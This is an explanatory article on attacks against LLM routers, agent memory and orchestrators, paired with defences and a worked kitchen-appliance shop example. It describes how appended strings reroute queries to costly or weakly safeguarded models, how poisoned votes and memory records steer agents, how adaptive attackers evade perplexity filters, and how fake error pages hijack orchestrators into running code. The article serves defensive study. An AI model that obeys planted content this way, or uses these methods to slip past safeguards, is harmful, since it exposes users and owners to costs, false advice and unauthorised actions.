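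- **Unify** normally sent 49% of the test queries to GPT-4o and the rest to the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. The strings moved between 79% and 91% of the cheap model's queries to GPT-4o, and the cost of 72 queries rose from $0.13 to about $0.22, or 1.7 times.
- **NotDiamond** already sent 82% of queries to GPT-4o. The strings moved only 15% to 21% of the remainder, and sent a few queries the other way.
- **OpenRouter** sent 96% of queries to Llama-3-70b and 4% to GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 strings moved every query to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25, more than eight times. The other 31 had no effect.

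Much of the difference in cost comes from how thrifty each service was to begin with. Suppose a router normally sends a fraction p of queries to the strong model, which costs r times as much per query as the weak one. If an attacker moves every query to the strong model, the bill grows by a factor of

r / (1 − p + p × r)

This is always less than 1/p, however expensive the strong model is, if the replies stay the same length. An attacker can therefore cause greater losses for owners whose routers save them more money. The bill could at most roughly double on Unify, where p was 0.49, but could in principle grow up to 25-fold on OpenRouter, where p was 0.04.

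Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, made the attack more practical. Their attacker knows only which model the target router picks. The attacker sends the router 120 queries, trains a stand-in to imitate its choices, and uses the stand-in to develop text to add to the end of a question. On OpenRouter, the 120 queries cost $0.98, and the added text raised the share of queries reaching expensive models from 27% to 74%, averaged over six sets of questions. On the two sets for which the paper reports prices, the average price per token rose 2.7 and 2.9 times.

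The share of queries reaching an expensive model rose from 56% to 95% on the matrix-factorisation router, but only from 67% to 74% on the P2L router, where asking the model to reason step by step worked equally well. These figures include queries that would have reached an expensive model anyway, so the rise matters more than the final percentage.

Cascades, which try the cheap model first, have a similar weakness. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied cascades that answer questions about images. They altered images to lower the cheap model's confidence, so that the system passed the attacker's queries to the expensive model. A cascade still bases its decision on something the attacker can influence, even though it does not have to guess a query's difficulty in advance.

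Most of the models in these tests are now old. Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 from 2024. In Tang and colleagues' test on OpenRouter, the expensive models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. The models' age affects the rerouting rates less than the other results, because these routers choose a model before either one receives the query. The increases in cost depend on the models' prices and would be different today. Vendors have had time to change their routers since 2024, although the newer attack still worked on OpenRouter.

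### Weaker answers and weaker safeguards

Zhang and colleagues tested all three purposes on the RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They found it harder to divert queries to the weak model than to the strong one. On the matrix-factorisation router, attack strings sent 97.4% of mathematics problems to the weak model and cut the score from 38.0 to 15.1, but similar strings barely changed the score on the LLM router. The researchers suggest that odd text makes a query look more complicated, which works against an attacker who wants it to look simple.

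The safety test used 50 harmful questions and four jailbreak versions of each, making 250 prompts. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them and Mixtral to 76%. When the matrix-factorisation router chose between the two models, the system gave harmful answers to 42.8% of the prompts before the attack and 73.4% after it.

The change in models explains almost all of this increase. If the weak model receives a fraction w of the prompts, the expected rate of harmful answers is

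w × 76% + (1 − w) × 10.4%

With half the prompts going to each model, the formula gives 43.2%. The attack raised the weak model's share to 96.2%, for which the formula gives 73.5%. Both results are within half a percentage point of the measurements. The attack did not have to weaken either model's safeguards, because one model already had few.

The LLM router was more resistant but still vulnerable. Its rate of harmful answers was 40.4% without an attack and stayed at about 39% when the attacker used strings built from the router's scores or internal workings. It rose to 50.8% when the attacker used readable text that another language model had written to resemble simple queries. An owner who tested only the technically stronger attacks would have concluded that this router was safe from attack.

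A system that answers more than 40% of harmful prompts before any attack on its router needs better safeguards regardless of that attack. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found a similar problem with routing between GPT-4o and the weaker Mistral-7B. Even without a rerouting attack, most of the harmful test prompts went to Mistral-7B, and more of them succeeded as a result. A dangerous question can be short and simply worded, so a router that measures only difficulty may treat it as routine.

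### The claim about GPT-5

In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 was released, the AI security vendor Adversa claimed that users could get around GPT-5's safeguards by steering its router. According to Zhang and colleagues' account of the claim, adding a short request for a quick reply before a harmful question made the router pick a faster, less secure model, which then answered the question.

A harmful answer is not enough to support this claim. ChatGPT did not show which model the router had picked, so an outsider could not tell a change of model from an ordinary jailbreak. The added words might have weakened the same model's refusal, or that model might have answered on that attempt without them. Adversa also sells protection against such attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite the claim as a reason for their research but did not test GPT-5.

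Plain-language instructions could plausibly still steer this router, although they usually failed on the open-source ones. Shafran and colleagues tried four instructions asking for a query to be treated as complex. These led the similarity router to send every open-ended question to the strong model, and one instruction worked almost perfectly on the BERT router. In most other cases the instructions did little or backfired. On the matrix-factorisation router, they moved no queries to the strong model and moved many to the weak one, including all the mathematics problems that would otherwise have gone to the strong model.

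The open-source routers learned from examples of which model answered better and were not trained to follow requests about routing, so they score an instruction like any other text. By contrast, OpenAI said when it launched GPT-5 that the router would consider a user's explicit intent, such as a request to think hard. A product that responds to such requests deliberately lets users influence the choice of model. This is harmless if the user only gets a faster or more careful answer, but it can be harmful if one of the models will answer questions that the others refuse.

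Tang and colleagues provide better, though still indirect, evidence that outsiders could move GPT-5's router towards its more expensive Thinking mode. They asked ChatGPT 50 questions with and without text they had developed on OpenRouter. A language model judged the replies to the altered questions better in 64% of comparisons. They also trained a classifier to distinguish Thinking replies from replies by the faster Instant mode. The classifier's scores averaged 0.87 for Thinking replies and 0.23 for Instant replies. ChatGPT's replies averaged 0.41 for the original questions and 0.69 for the altered ones.

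The added text could have changed the style of a reply without changing the model. In a separate check with GPT-4, such text did not reduce accuracy on 30 mathematics problems, but the check did not test for changes in style. The results make rerouting likely but do not prove it, and they concern rerouting in the opposite direction from the one Adversa claimed.

The ChatGPT router that Adversa described no longer switches free users and Go subscribers to reasoning models, but OpenAI's Dots assistants still choose their own models. A current test would have to cover each product separately, and would be far more convincing if OpenAI released records of which model answered.

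### Poisoned ratings

An attacker can also influence a router before anyone installs it. Many routers learn from public votes on models' answers, and anyone can vote on a site such as Chatbot Arena. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, tested what would happen if some of those votes were hostile. They copied a tenth of the training data, choosing the easiest questions, then added a nonsense phrase to each copy and labelled it as needing the strong model. They trained routers on the original data and the altered copies together.

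The LLM router sent 97.9% of test questions containing the phrase to the strong model, and the matrix-factorisation router sent 85.9%. On questions without the phrase, the LLM router's accuracy fell by 4.8% and the matrix-factorisation router's by 0.2%. A buyer who tested either router on normal questions might therefore notice nothing wrong.

The attack almost never worked on the similarity router, succeeding 0% of the time with a short phrase and 1.3% with a longer one. This router has no trained parameters that could store a link between the phrase and the strong model. It is still vulnerable to strings added at query time, which Shafran and colleagues used to move at least 90% of its weak-model queries to the strong model.

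The amount of poisoned data required is another reason for owners to worry less. Lin and colleagues altered a dataset directly and did not try to get false votes past a real site's checks. To poison a tenth of a collection of 38,500 questions, an attacker would have to place nearly 4,000 entries without the site noticing. An insider or a compromised data supplier could do this more easily. A router's owner should know where its training votes came from, limit how much any one account can contribute, and keep the training data so that investigators can search it if the router misbehaves.

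### Filters and attackers who know about them

The strings in these attacks often look like gibberish, so a simple defense is to filter queries by perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to a language model. Even an old, small model can compute it with little processing power. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter caught 97% of altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

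The paper also tests an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it. This attacker looked for strings that raised the router's score while keeping perplexity close to normal. With the same cut-off, the filter caught none of the altered queries in the example that the paper reports. Across ten strings, it did slightly better on mathematics problems, but on the other questions it was little better than chance. Keeping perplexity close to normal did make the attack less effective. On exam questions, for instance, its success rate against the BERT router fell from 100% to 66%.

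Attackers may not need to adapt to get past a defense. Zhang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter missed every attack that used readable text. Of the two general-purpose safety filters they tried, one flagged nearly all normal queries along with the attacks, and the other did about as well as guessing. Taking a majority vote among the four routers also failed, because text that worked on one usually worked on the others.

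The RerouteGuard filter is a small model trained to classify whether two queries belong to the same category, normal or hostile. It compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks the query if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. In tests, it caught nearly all new strings from the three attack methods that supplied its training examples, taking about nine milliseconds per query. It also correctly handled 96% of hard but legitimate questions, which are the legitimate queries most likely to resemble an attack.

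Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attackers against their filter, RerouteGuard. An attacker who could see the scores from both the router and the filter never succeeded. One with access to the internal workings of both succeeded in 26% to 32% of attempts, compared with 86% to 99% without the filter. These are good results, but they come from the filter's designers, who tried only one setting for how the attacker balanced fooling the router against avoiding the filter. The results also do not cover the method Tang and colleagues published later.

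If attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag legitimate queries. Suppose 100 of 100,000 queries are attacks, and the filter catches all of them but wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest. It will raise about 2,600 alarms, about 2,500 of them false. Blocking every flagged query would turn away far more legitimate customers than attackers, so the owner needs a milder response, such as applying a stricter spending limit or asking the customer to rephrase.

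### Budgets for the support assistant

The kitchen-appliance shop can limit its losses without detecting any attacks. Suppose its assistant receives 100,000 messages a month, and each answer costs $0.002 from the cheap model or $0.02 from the strong one. These prices are invented, but a tenfold gap is realistic. The router normally sends 20% of messages to the strong model, so the shop pays $400 for those and $160 for the rest.

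An attacker now sends 10,000 extra messages, all altered to reach the strong model. The table compares what happens with and without a cap that keeps the strong model's share at 20%.

| Situation | Strong-model answers | Cheap-model answers | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 20,000 | 80,000 | $560 |
| 10,000 hostile messages, no cap | 30,000 | 80,000 | $760 |
| 10,000 hostile messages, 20% cap | 22,000 | 88,000 | $616 |
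| Every normal message rerouted | 100,000 | 0 | $2,000 |

The cap enforces the policy directly. Ordinary software counts the strong model's answers and sends further messages to the cheap model once the limit is reached, whatever the router's score. The wording of a message cannot change the count. But the cap also means that an attack meant to raise the shop's bill can reduce the quality of its service. If the hostile messages arrive first, they use 10,000 of the 22,000 strong answers and leave 12,000 for honest customers, who need 20,000. The remaining 8,000 difficult questions get weaker answers.

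Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often and adjusting the threshold for each of them. This would stop one account from using up everyone's share. It would also affect honest customers with difficult problems, and it doesn't work on new users until they have sent enough messages. An attacker can exploit this delay by opening many accounts, even one per message.

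The shop can make fake accounts less useful by reserving part of the budget for accounts that have spent money. It could keep 18,000 strong answers for customers who have bought an appliance and leave 4,000 for everyone else. An attacker with a thousand free accounts could then use up only the smaller pool. Visitors who have not bought anything would get worse service during an attack, but customers who need help with an appliance they bought would still get strong answers.

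Limits on each account also fail if the hostile text comes from someone other than the customer. If the router scores the whole prompt, a phrase planted on a web page could raise the scores of innocent customers' prompts and use up their allowances. Shafran and colleagues mention such indirect attacks as a topic for future research. The shop can remove much of the risk by having the router score only the customer's own message, though the router might then underestimate questions that are difficult because of an attached document.

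### Equal safeguards and the lesson of TLS

Budgets don't stop a user who wants the cheap model because it has weaker safeguards. The best protection is to give that model equally strong safeguards, so that switching models gains the attacker nothing. If the cheap model in Zhang and colleagues' test had given harmful answers at GPT-4o's rate, the system's rate would have stayed at 10.4% even if the attacker had redirected every query.

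TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, had a similar problem. A browser and a server begin a connection by agreeing on a protocol version and an encryption method. For years, many supported old versions so they could connect to old equipment. An attacker between them could disrupt the first attempts to connect until the browser tried a version weak enough to break. The POODLE attack of 2014 used this to force connections down to SSL 3.0, which dated from 1996. A year later, the FREAK and Logjam attacks made servers use deliberately weak keys left over from American export rules of the 1990s.

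Engineers protected the negotiation. A browser that fell back to an older version could now signal this to the server, which would refuse the connection if it supported a newer version. In TLS 1.3, the server also signs a record of the negotiation, so the browser can detect changes. Engineers also removed the weak options. Browser makers turned off SSL 3.0 and later the first two versions of TLS, and TLS 1.3 dropped the old key exchanges and ciphers that had made many attacks possible.

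Protecting the negotiation works because the browser and the server are both designed to connect securely. In an AI system, similar protection, such as a signature on the query, can help when a middleman alters an honest user's query, but not when the user is the attacker, because the signature would only confirm that the user wrote the hostile text. Removing weak options works in both cases, since an attacker cannot downgrade a connection or a conversation to an option the system no longer offers.

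The shop should therefore test every model with the same harmful requests before adding it to the router's list, and again whenever the provider updates it. Backup models that answer only during an outage need the same tests, since an attacker may be able to wait for an outage or cause one. The shop should also run the same checks on incoming messages and outgoing replies for every model. If a cheap model still fails, the shop can restrict it to tasks where a bad answer does little harm, such as reporting a delivery date, or leave it off the list.

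Some messages should bypass the router. A rule can send any message that mentions gas, smoke or an electric shock to the strong model and add the shop's emergency instructions. Someone could easily word a message to avoid the rule, but a customer reporting a real emergency has no reason to do so.

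## Protecting what the system remembers and retrieves

A false record in long-term memory can affect every later session that retrieves it, whereas a rerouted query affects only one answer. Similarly, a poisoned DNS cache returns the same false address to everyone who queries it. The attacker has to succeed only once and may no longer be present when the harm occurs.

### How a message becomes a memory

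When a customer tells the kitchen shop's assistant that the seal on a blender has split, the assistant first has to decide whether to save anything. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways agents write a record. An agent may obey an explicit request to remember something. It may follow a standing rule from its developer, such as to save useful information, and judge for itself what qualifies. It may summarize a conversation when the conversation ends or grows too long. Or it may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

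The software stores the record with the list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning, and later ranks records by how close their vectors are to that of a new message. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, write the score as

score = w × (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

where q is the vector for the message, m the vector for the record, and w a weight that most systems leave at 1. The fraction is larger the more nearly the two vectors point the same way. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the message is (0.8, 0.6), a record at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and one at (1, 0) scores 0.8, so the first ranks higher. The model receives the text of a fixed number of top-scoring records. Nothing in the usual score depends on who wrote a record or whether it is true.

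Some recalled text, such as a customer's preferred name, is only content. Recalled text becomes part of the control plane when it shapes the next plan. If the orchestrator reads in a note that staff refund blenders with split seals without asking for them back, it may skip the warranty check and go straight to the refund. Skills have the most direct effect, because the agent follows their steps. An owner can't easily sort harmless notes from influential ones in advance, since both are free text.

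### Three gates for a false record

A false record does harm only if the system saves it, later retrieves it and then acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured these three steps separately. The attacker controls only what one tool returns on one occasion. The researchers added hostile text to a tool result in the first session of each of 93 series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, and the agent then continued with ordinary work. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five memory systems.

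A-Mem, which keeps linked notes, saved the hostile text in 99% of runs and retrieved it in 90% of later tasks. The agent acted on it in 23% of those, or 21% of all later tasks. That overall rate was 8% for both Graphiti, which stores a graph of facts, and Mem0, which extracts short facts. Graphiti saved the text almost as often as A-Mem, so testing only that step would have made the two look equally dangerous. But Graphiti retrieved the text in only 33% of later tasks, because its search returns relations between things and can leave out the stored original. Mem0 saved the text in only 61% of runs, and the agent acted on just 14% of retrievals.

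After a language model revised the hostile text for each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose to between 9% and 46%, and between 30% and 71% of runs included at least one affected task. On Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in the model's input, the biggest change came at the third gate, where the share of retrievals that led to action rose from 24% to 64%.

Agents also copied the poisoned text into new records. With the revised text, 63% of A-Mem's poisoned retrievals included a later copy or rewritten record, so deleting the original would not have removed all the poisoned text from its memory.

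### Memories that select what they save

Early attacks assumed a store that keeps whatever someone puts into it. PoisonedRAG showed that a few crafted documents in a collection could control the answers of a model that retrieved from it. AgentPoison (2024) extended this to agents. Its attacker could write directly to the store and used a special phrase that retrieved the false record when it appeared in a later query.

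Many current systems extract and rewrite information before saving it, which weakens these older methods. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) retested AgentPoison through conversation instead of direct access. The attack succeeded 72% of the time on a personal assistant with plain storage. With selective memories, it succeeded 31% of the time on A-Mem, 2% on LangMem and 2% on Mem0. The extraction software dropped the trigger phrase as irrelevant, reworded it, or saved it separately from the false content.

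MemPoison overcomes this by combining the phrase and the false content into one coherent statement and making the phrase resemble a name, since rewriting tends to preserve names. It succeeded 77% to 95% of the time on the same three systems, across personal, medical and financial assistants. The attacker either talks to an assistant whose memory several people share or plants text that the victim's assistant will read. The phrase must also appear in a later request. This is a substantial extra requirement, although an attacker could meet it by planting the phrase in a document the user asks about.

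When Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes, an open-source agent, their success rate depended heavily on the model it used. The attack succeeded every time with several models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude saved the false record in only 20% of attempts. In a separate test, where other software did the saving and Claude only wrote the answers, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a careful model helps more when it decides what to save than when it answers from records already in memory.

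### Outsiders with no access to the agent

Dash and colleagues trace memory poisoning to nine weaknesses. Two are in the models, which cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data or track which source supplied which statement. Two more are in developers' instructions, which define vaguely what to save and call for summaries without separating trusted sources from untrusted ones.

The other five weaknesses are in the surrounding software. Nothing checks a record between the decision to save it and the moment it is stored. Text from all sources goes into the same input. An outsider can supply enough text to trigger a summary while the hostile text is still present. Nothing inspects new skills. An agent that refines its own skills may also build on a hostile step because that step ran without errors.

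The researchers' benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. The attacker can only place text where the agent will read it, and doesn't know the model or the contents of the memory. The tests covered the agents Hermes and OpenClaw, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "followed later" is the share of saved records that influenced a follow-up session. The paper's "attack success rate" covers only the first gate, saving.

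| Class of attack | What it relies on | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed later | Hermes: saved | Hermes: followed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Outside text asks the agent to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Conditional command | The request takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition | Repeated claims look important to a summariser | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
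| Plausible fact | False information fits the agent's rule for what to save | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False precedent | A made-up record describes a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Poisoned skill | A task the agent turns into a procedure has a hostile step | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Hermes has a looser rule for saving and summarises sooner. It also loads its saved notes into every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that features meant to help agents with long tasks also make them easier to poison. However, the results come from a single model, and the email, web and Slack tests presented the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of through a real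 tool call.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested office assistants against an attacker who could only send emails and calendar invitations. The tests covered 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models. The assistants saved the hostile content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. A politely stated falsehood, such as a colleague's supposed new address, often worked as well as a command, though it was much less likely to make an assistant exceed its permissions.

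The studies differ most in their saving rates. Torres and colleagues report 98%, far above the 34% average on OpenClaw, probably because their assistants process every incoming message into memory. Their 60% is hard to compare with MemoryDojo's 8% to 21% because they tested each false record with a matching request, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, relevant or not. Torres and colleagues ran their tests in a memory that held five days of simulated work.

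The results on large memories also appear to conflict, because the attackers differ in what they control. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations, poisoning affected at most 5% of later tasks, though with one system it still affected at least one task in 45% of runs. Their MemoryDojo attacker depends on whatever tasks come next. The MemPoison attacker arranges for the later query to match the poisoned record, which ranked first for more than 95% of queries containing its phrase, even among 7,000 harmless records. A large memory therefore offers little protection against someone who can influence both the records and the queries, as any customer of the kitchen shop can if customers share its memory.

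### Recommendations planted for profit

Memory poisoning has also reached commercial products. *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers, describes links that plant recommendations in assistants' memories, a practice the researchers call AI Recommendation Poisoning. Dash and colleagues cite the report alongside 2025 cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock.

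A planted recommendation is hard to notice because an assistant that favours one supplier of blender parts can still give fluent and mostly accurate answers. A shop that looks only for stolen data or unauthorised payments would miss it. These reports show that the problem exists outside research benchmarks, but none of the studies above measured how often it harms users of commercial assistants.

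### Filters and limits on saving

There is less evidence about defences than about attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found direct tests for only 278 of 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard.

Filters built for prompt injection miss many attacks that look like ordinary information. The best filter Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or patterns but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with the same method, which caught 85% of commands but only 6% of polite falsehoods. Retraining did not help much in Dash and colleagues' tests, probably because a plausible false fact contains nothing suspicious to detect.

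Perplexity filters, which reject surprising text, also discard useful records. With Wang and colleagues' strictest cut-off, the MemPoison attack still succeeded 40% of the time, and the agent's accuracy on normal questions was 71%. With the loosest cut-off, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, and accuracy was 86%.

Torres and colleagues propose stricter rules about what an agent may save. In the strictest version, a language model scores each proposed record on seven points, including its source, whether it contains instructions and whether it contradicts other records. Ordinary software combines the scores, and a second model checks for signs that someone manipulated the first. These rules let through about 15% of hostile records with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a check at retrieval cut the attacks' overall success rate to below 12% with the other three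 models and to 20% with Llama.

The defence appeared to reduce usefulness only slightly. In tests with A-Mem, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system also has to make up to two extra model calls for each record it considers saving, and another when it retrieves. The researchers chose the defence's weights by intuition, and the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. It would probably perform worse against someone who has studied the checklist.

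The shop can avoid some of this work by storing less data. It doesn't need a free-text note about a customer's warranty if the order database already has the purchase date. Looking up the date each time takes an extra query, but it leaves no note for an outsider to falsify.

### Labels of origin that survive a summary

A label that records where text came from is useful only if it stays attached when the text is rewritten. If the shop's web-reading agent summarises a hostile page and signs the summary, the signature doesn't show that the content came from an outside source.

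*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tracks where each memory record came from. Each record carries its writer's signature and a list of the earlier records that influenced it, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each link. If every link in a chain from an outside source to a new record reaches a threshold strength, the new record inherits the source's untrusted label. The agent can still recall that record and use it in an answer, but a separate gate blocks sensitive actions, such as sending money or running code, if the records that justify them have an untrusted ancestor.

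The threshold is difficult to set because the measured influence can fade with each rewrite. In one of the paper's examples, the strength of the link at step k is

strength = 0.9 × 0.7^(k − 1)

The first link has a strength of 0.9, but the fifth has only 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would lose the label at the fifth rewrite, while 0.1 would keep it. A lower threshold is safer but will mark more harmless records as untrusted, so the gate will block more legitimate work. The strengths are also estimates, and in one version they come from another language model, which can make mistakes.

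Most of the evidence comes from scripted tests with fixed attacks. Of the three kinds of attack tested, signatures alone stopped only the one in which the false records lacked a trusted signature, while MemLineage stopped all three. In a small trial with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 attempts without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few attempts, the trial cannot rule out a true rate as high as 16% with MemLineage. The labels themselves added less than a millisecond to each operation.

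The shop benefits because customers' notes remain available for conversation. Withholding suspicious memories would be simpler and would also stop the attack, but the assistant would lose access to useful facts. The same kind of label can stay attached to text throughout a system, not just in its memory.

### Agreement among records

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares records with one another. The system retrieves several related memories, works out the reasoning each would lead to, and treats a record as suspect if its reasoning differs from the rest. If four earlier refund cases began with a check of the order and a fifth skipped it, the fifth would stand out. The comparison is useful because, as *A-MemGuard* points out, a record that looks harmless alone may become dangerous only in a particular situation. The system also saves what it learns as a lesson for the future.

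A-MemGuard suits records of how an agent solved a problem. Torres and colleagues object that it does not apply to plain facts, which contain no reasoning to compare. For example, a note that a courier's claims office has a new address contains little to analyse, and the system may have no other note on the subject. *MemForm* (2026) met this problem when it adapted A-MemGuard for a benchmark. Its version skips the consensus check when there is only one record, because a single record cannot form a consensus.

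Comparing facts directly would not fully solve this. When the courier really moves, the first correct note will contradict all the old ones. An attacker may also be able to forge enough notes to form the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that add few records but fails when someone floods the memory with consistent forgeries.

*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for signs of coordinated attacks in the records' metadata as well as their contents. For the shop, this could mean checking whether a dozen new accounts supplied the same claim on the same afternoon. This check would not catch a single false fact from an established customer.

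A-MemGuard had mixed results in tests by Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival defence. When it protected agents using GPT-5.4-mini, the AgentPoison attack still succeeded 65% of the time on one set of hospital records, but 12% on another and 7% on a set of general questions. Owners should test a consensus check like this on their own kind of records before relying on it.

### Repairing a poisoned memory

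Liu and colleagues' system, DREAM, gradually reduces the influence of suspicious records instead of deleting them. It adds a little random noise to each record's vector and measures how well the record holds up. Records that do unusually badly become suspect, and their weight w in the retrieval score falls after each round:

new w = w × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × s) × (1 − c)

Here s is the level of suspicion and c is how useful the record has been, both from 0 to 1, and λ₀ and k are settings. With λ₀ = 0.4, k = 10, s = 0.2 and c = 0, λ is 1.2. A weight of 1 then falls to 0.30 after one round and 0.09 after two. Harmless records can recover their weight, so penalizing one by mistake does less harm than deleting it.

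On one set of hospital records, DREAM cut AgentPoison's success from 100% to 2% and raised accuracy on normal questions from 71% to 85%. But it was sensitive to its settings, and raising k too far reduced another agent's accuracy from 61% to 32%. The method also assumes that most of the memory is sound.

Two of DREAM's three measures depend on the noise and the length of a record's vector, but not on the vector's direction. When software gives every vector the same length, as some does, those two measures cannot distinguish a false record from a true one. The third depends on how close a record is to the average of the whole memory, and a plausible false claim about blenders may be as close as a true one.

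If the shop knows which source was hostile, tracing is more reliable than looking for odd vectors. The shop can find every record from that source, then every summary and skill that used those records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that does part of this for skills. It links each skill to the past runs that support it and withdraws the skill from search if someone deletes one of those runs. Without such links, the shop may have to restore an old copy of the whole memory and lose every good record saved since. Neither method reverses actions already taken, so staff would also have to review refunds that relied on the false records.

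### Expiry and authority

DNS gives every record an expiry time, and a memory store could do the same. Some memory systems already delete records that seem unimportant, but an attacker can make a false record look important. Wang and colleagues found that MemPoison therefore still succeeded 90% of the time after 40 rounds of ordinary conversation with this kind of deletion in place. A fixed expiry time does not depend on a record's content, so an attacker cannot extend it by changing the wording.

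The date must also carry over when a record is copied. When a DNS server passes on a saved answer, it gives only the answer's remaining lifetime. A memory system that summarises an old note usually creates a new record, which could make the note's lifetime start over. Since agents copy poisoned content into later records, a summary should expire no later than the first of its source records to expire.

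Expiring stored records may not make a system much less useful. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that keeps assessing records after saving them and retires stale or conflicting ones. The system outperformed the best competing memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by roughly two to eight percentage points. Those gains come from the whole system, not from expiry alone, and the tests did not involve attackers. Short lifetimes also give attackers more chances, as they do in DNS, because the system must learn each expired fact again.

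The second DNS practice is to accept information from a source only about what that source controls. The closest equivalent in these studies is MemLineage's set of rules about which sources may supply which details of an action. In a banking test, the payee and the amount could come only from a trusted bill. When the model proposed a payment with an attacker's details, the software replaced them with those from the bill. With this replacement, the agent completed five of six legitimate tasks and none of the attacks. When the software refused such payments instead, the agent completed four of the six legitimate tasks. The researchers took the trusted details from the test's answers, so a real business would still need a reliable source for them.

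This rule would stop some of the attacks above. An email about a colleague's new address would count only if it came from the colleague's verified account. A parts supplier could describe its own products but could not tell the assistant to prefer them, because that choice belongs to the user. The rule would not stop a source from lying about itself, or help if an attacker took over the colleague's account. It is also harder to apply than in DNS, where software compares two names. With free text, a person or a program has to decide what a note is about, and a language model can make mistakes when deciding this.

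Fixed categories make the decision easier. The shop could adopt rules like these, with lifetimes to suit its business:

| Kind of note | Accepted source | Lifetime | What it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred name or language | The customer concerned | Until the customer changes it | Replies to that customer |
| Reported fault | The customer concerned | Until the case closes | That case, but not approval of a refund |
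| Parcel delay | The courier's authenticated service | Seven days | Delivery estimates |
| Repair advice | The manufacturer, after staff approval | One year | Troubleshooting steps |
| Refund rules | The shop's policy database | Looked up each time, never saved | Refund decisions |

Ordinary software can enforce the source and the lifetime by checking an account and a date. The last column is harder to enforce, because once a note about a fault is in the orchestrator's input, it can influence any decision the orchestrator makes. The refund tool itself must therefore check the order and the policy before it pays.

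## Protecting the orchestrator's decisions about which agent acts

Reports from other agents can mislead an orchestrator, just as recalled notes can. The orchestrator reads one after almost every step, and part of it may come from a malicious web page or file. In 2025, researchers used such reports to make popular agent systems run malicious programs. One of the models involved had never done so when a user asked directly.

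### How an orchestrator picks the next agent

After each step, an orchestrator reads the result, any error messages and its own progress notes, then continues, retries or calls a different agent. Some centrally directed systems, such as Microsoft's Magentic-One, also keep a ledger to help the orchestrator stick to the task. The alternative, which Triedman and colleagues call a round robin, is for the agents to take turns in a fixed order. In all these designs, each agent sees part of the record of what the others have done.

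That record mixes data, such as the length of a warranty, with metadata, such as a message that the warranty page failed to load. The orchestrator receives both as text from the same agent, and whoever wrote the page could have written either.

Designers choose a central orchestrator because it can recover from errors that would stop a fixed sequence of agents. To recover, it acts on error messages, and attackers exploit this.

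Planning the whole task in advance gives errors less influence, but *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) found that an orchestrator with a ready-made plan sometimes delegated every step without reconsidering whether the overall aim was harmful. The agents given those steps often knew too little about the task to object. The tests used harmful prompts, but the same failure could occur when a model writes its plan after reading a hostile page.

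### A web page that poses as an error report

In control-flow hijacking, an attacker uses content to change which agents or tools an orchestrator calls, and in what order. For example, a user asks for a summary of a page that contains a fake error message. The message names a fix that only a more powerful agent, such as one that runs code, can apply. The agent reading the page reports the message as its result. The orchestrator mistakes it for a trusted agent's own status report and tells the code-running agent to apply the fix.

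Triedman and colleagues define the attack in terms of a system's sequence of actions. In simplified form, a normal task looks like this:

A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₖ(d) → Aₖ₊₁ → … → Aₙ

Each A is one agent's action, and Aₖ(d) is the step where an agent reads document d. A successful attack is a version of d that replaces everything after Aₖ with actions the attacker chose. The earlier steps stay the same, so checking the plan at the start of the task would not reveal the attack.

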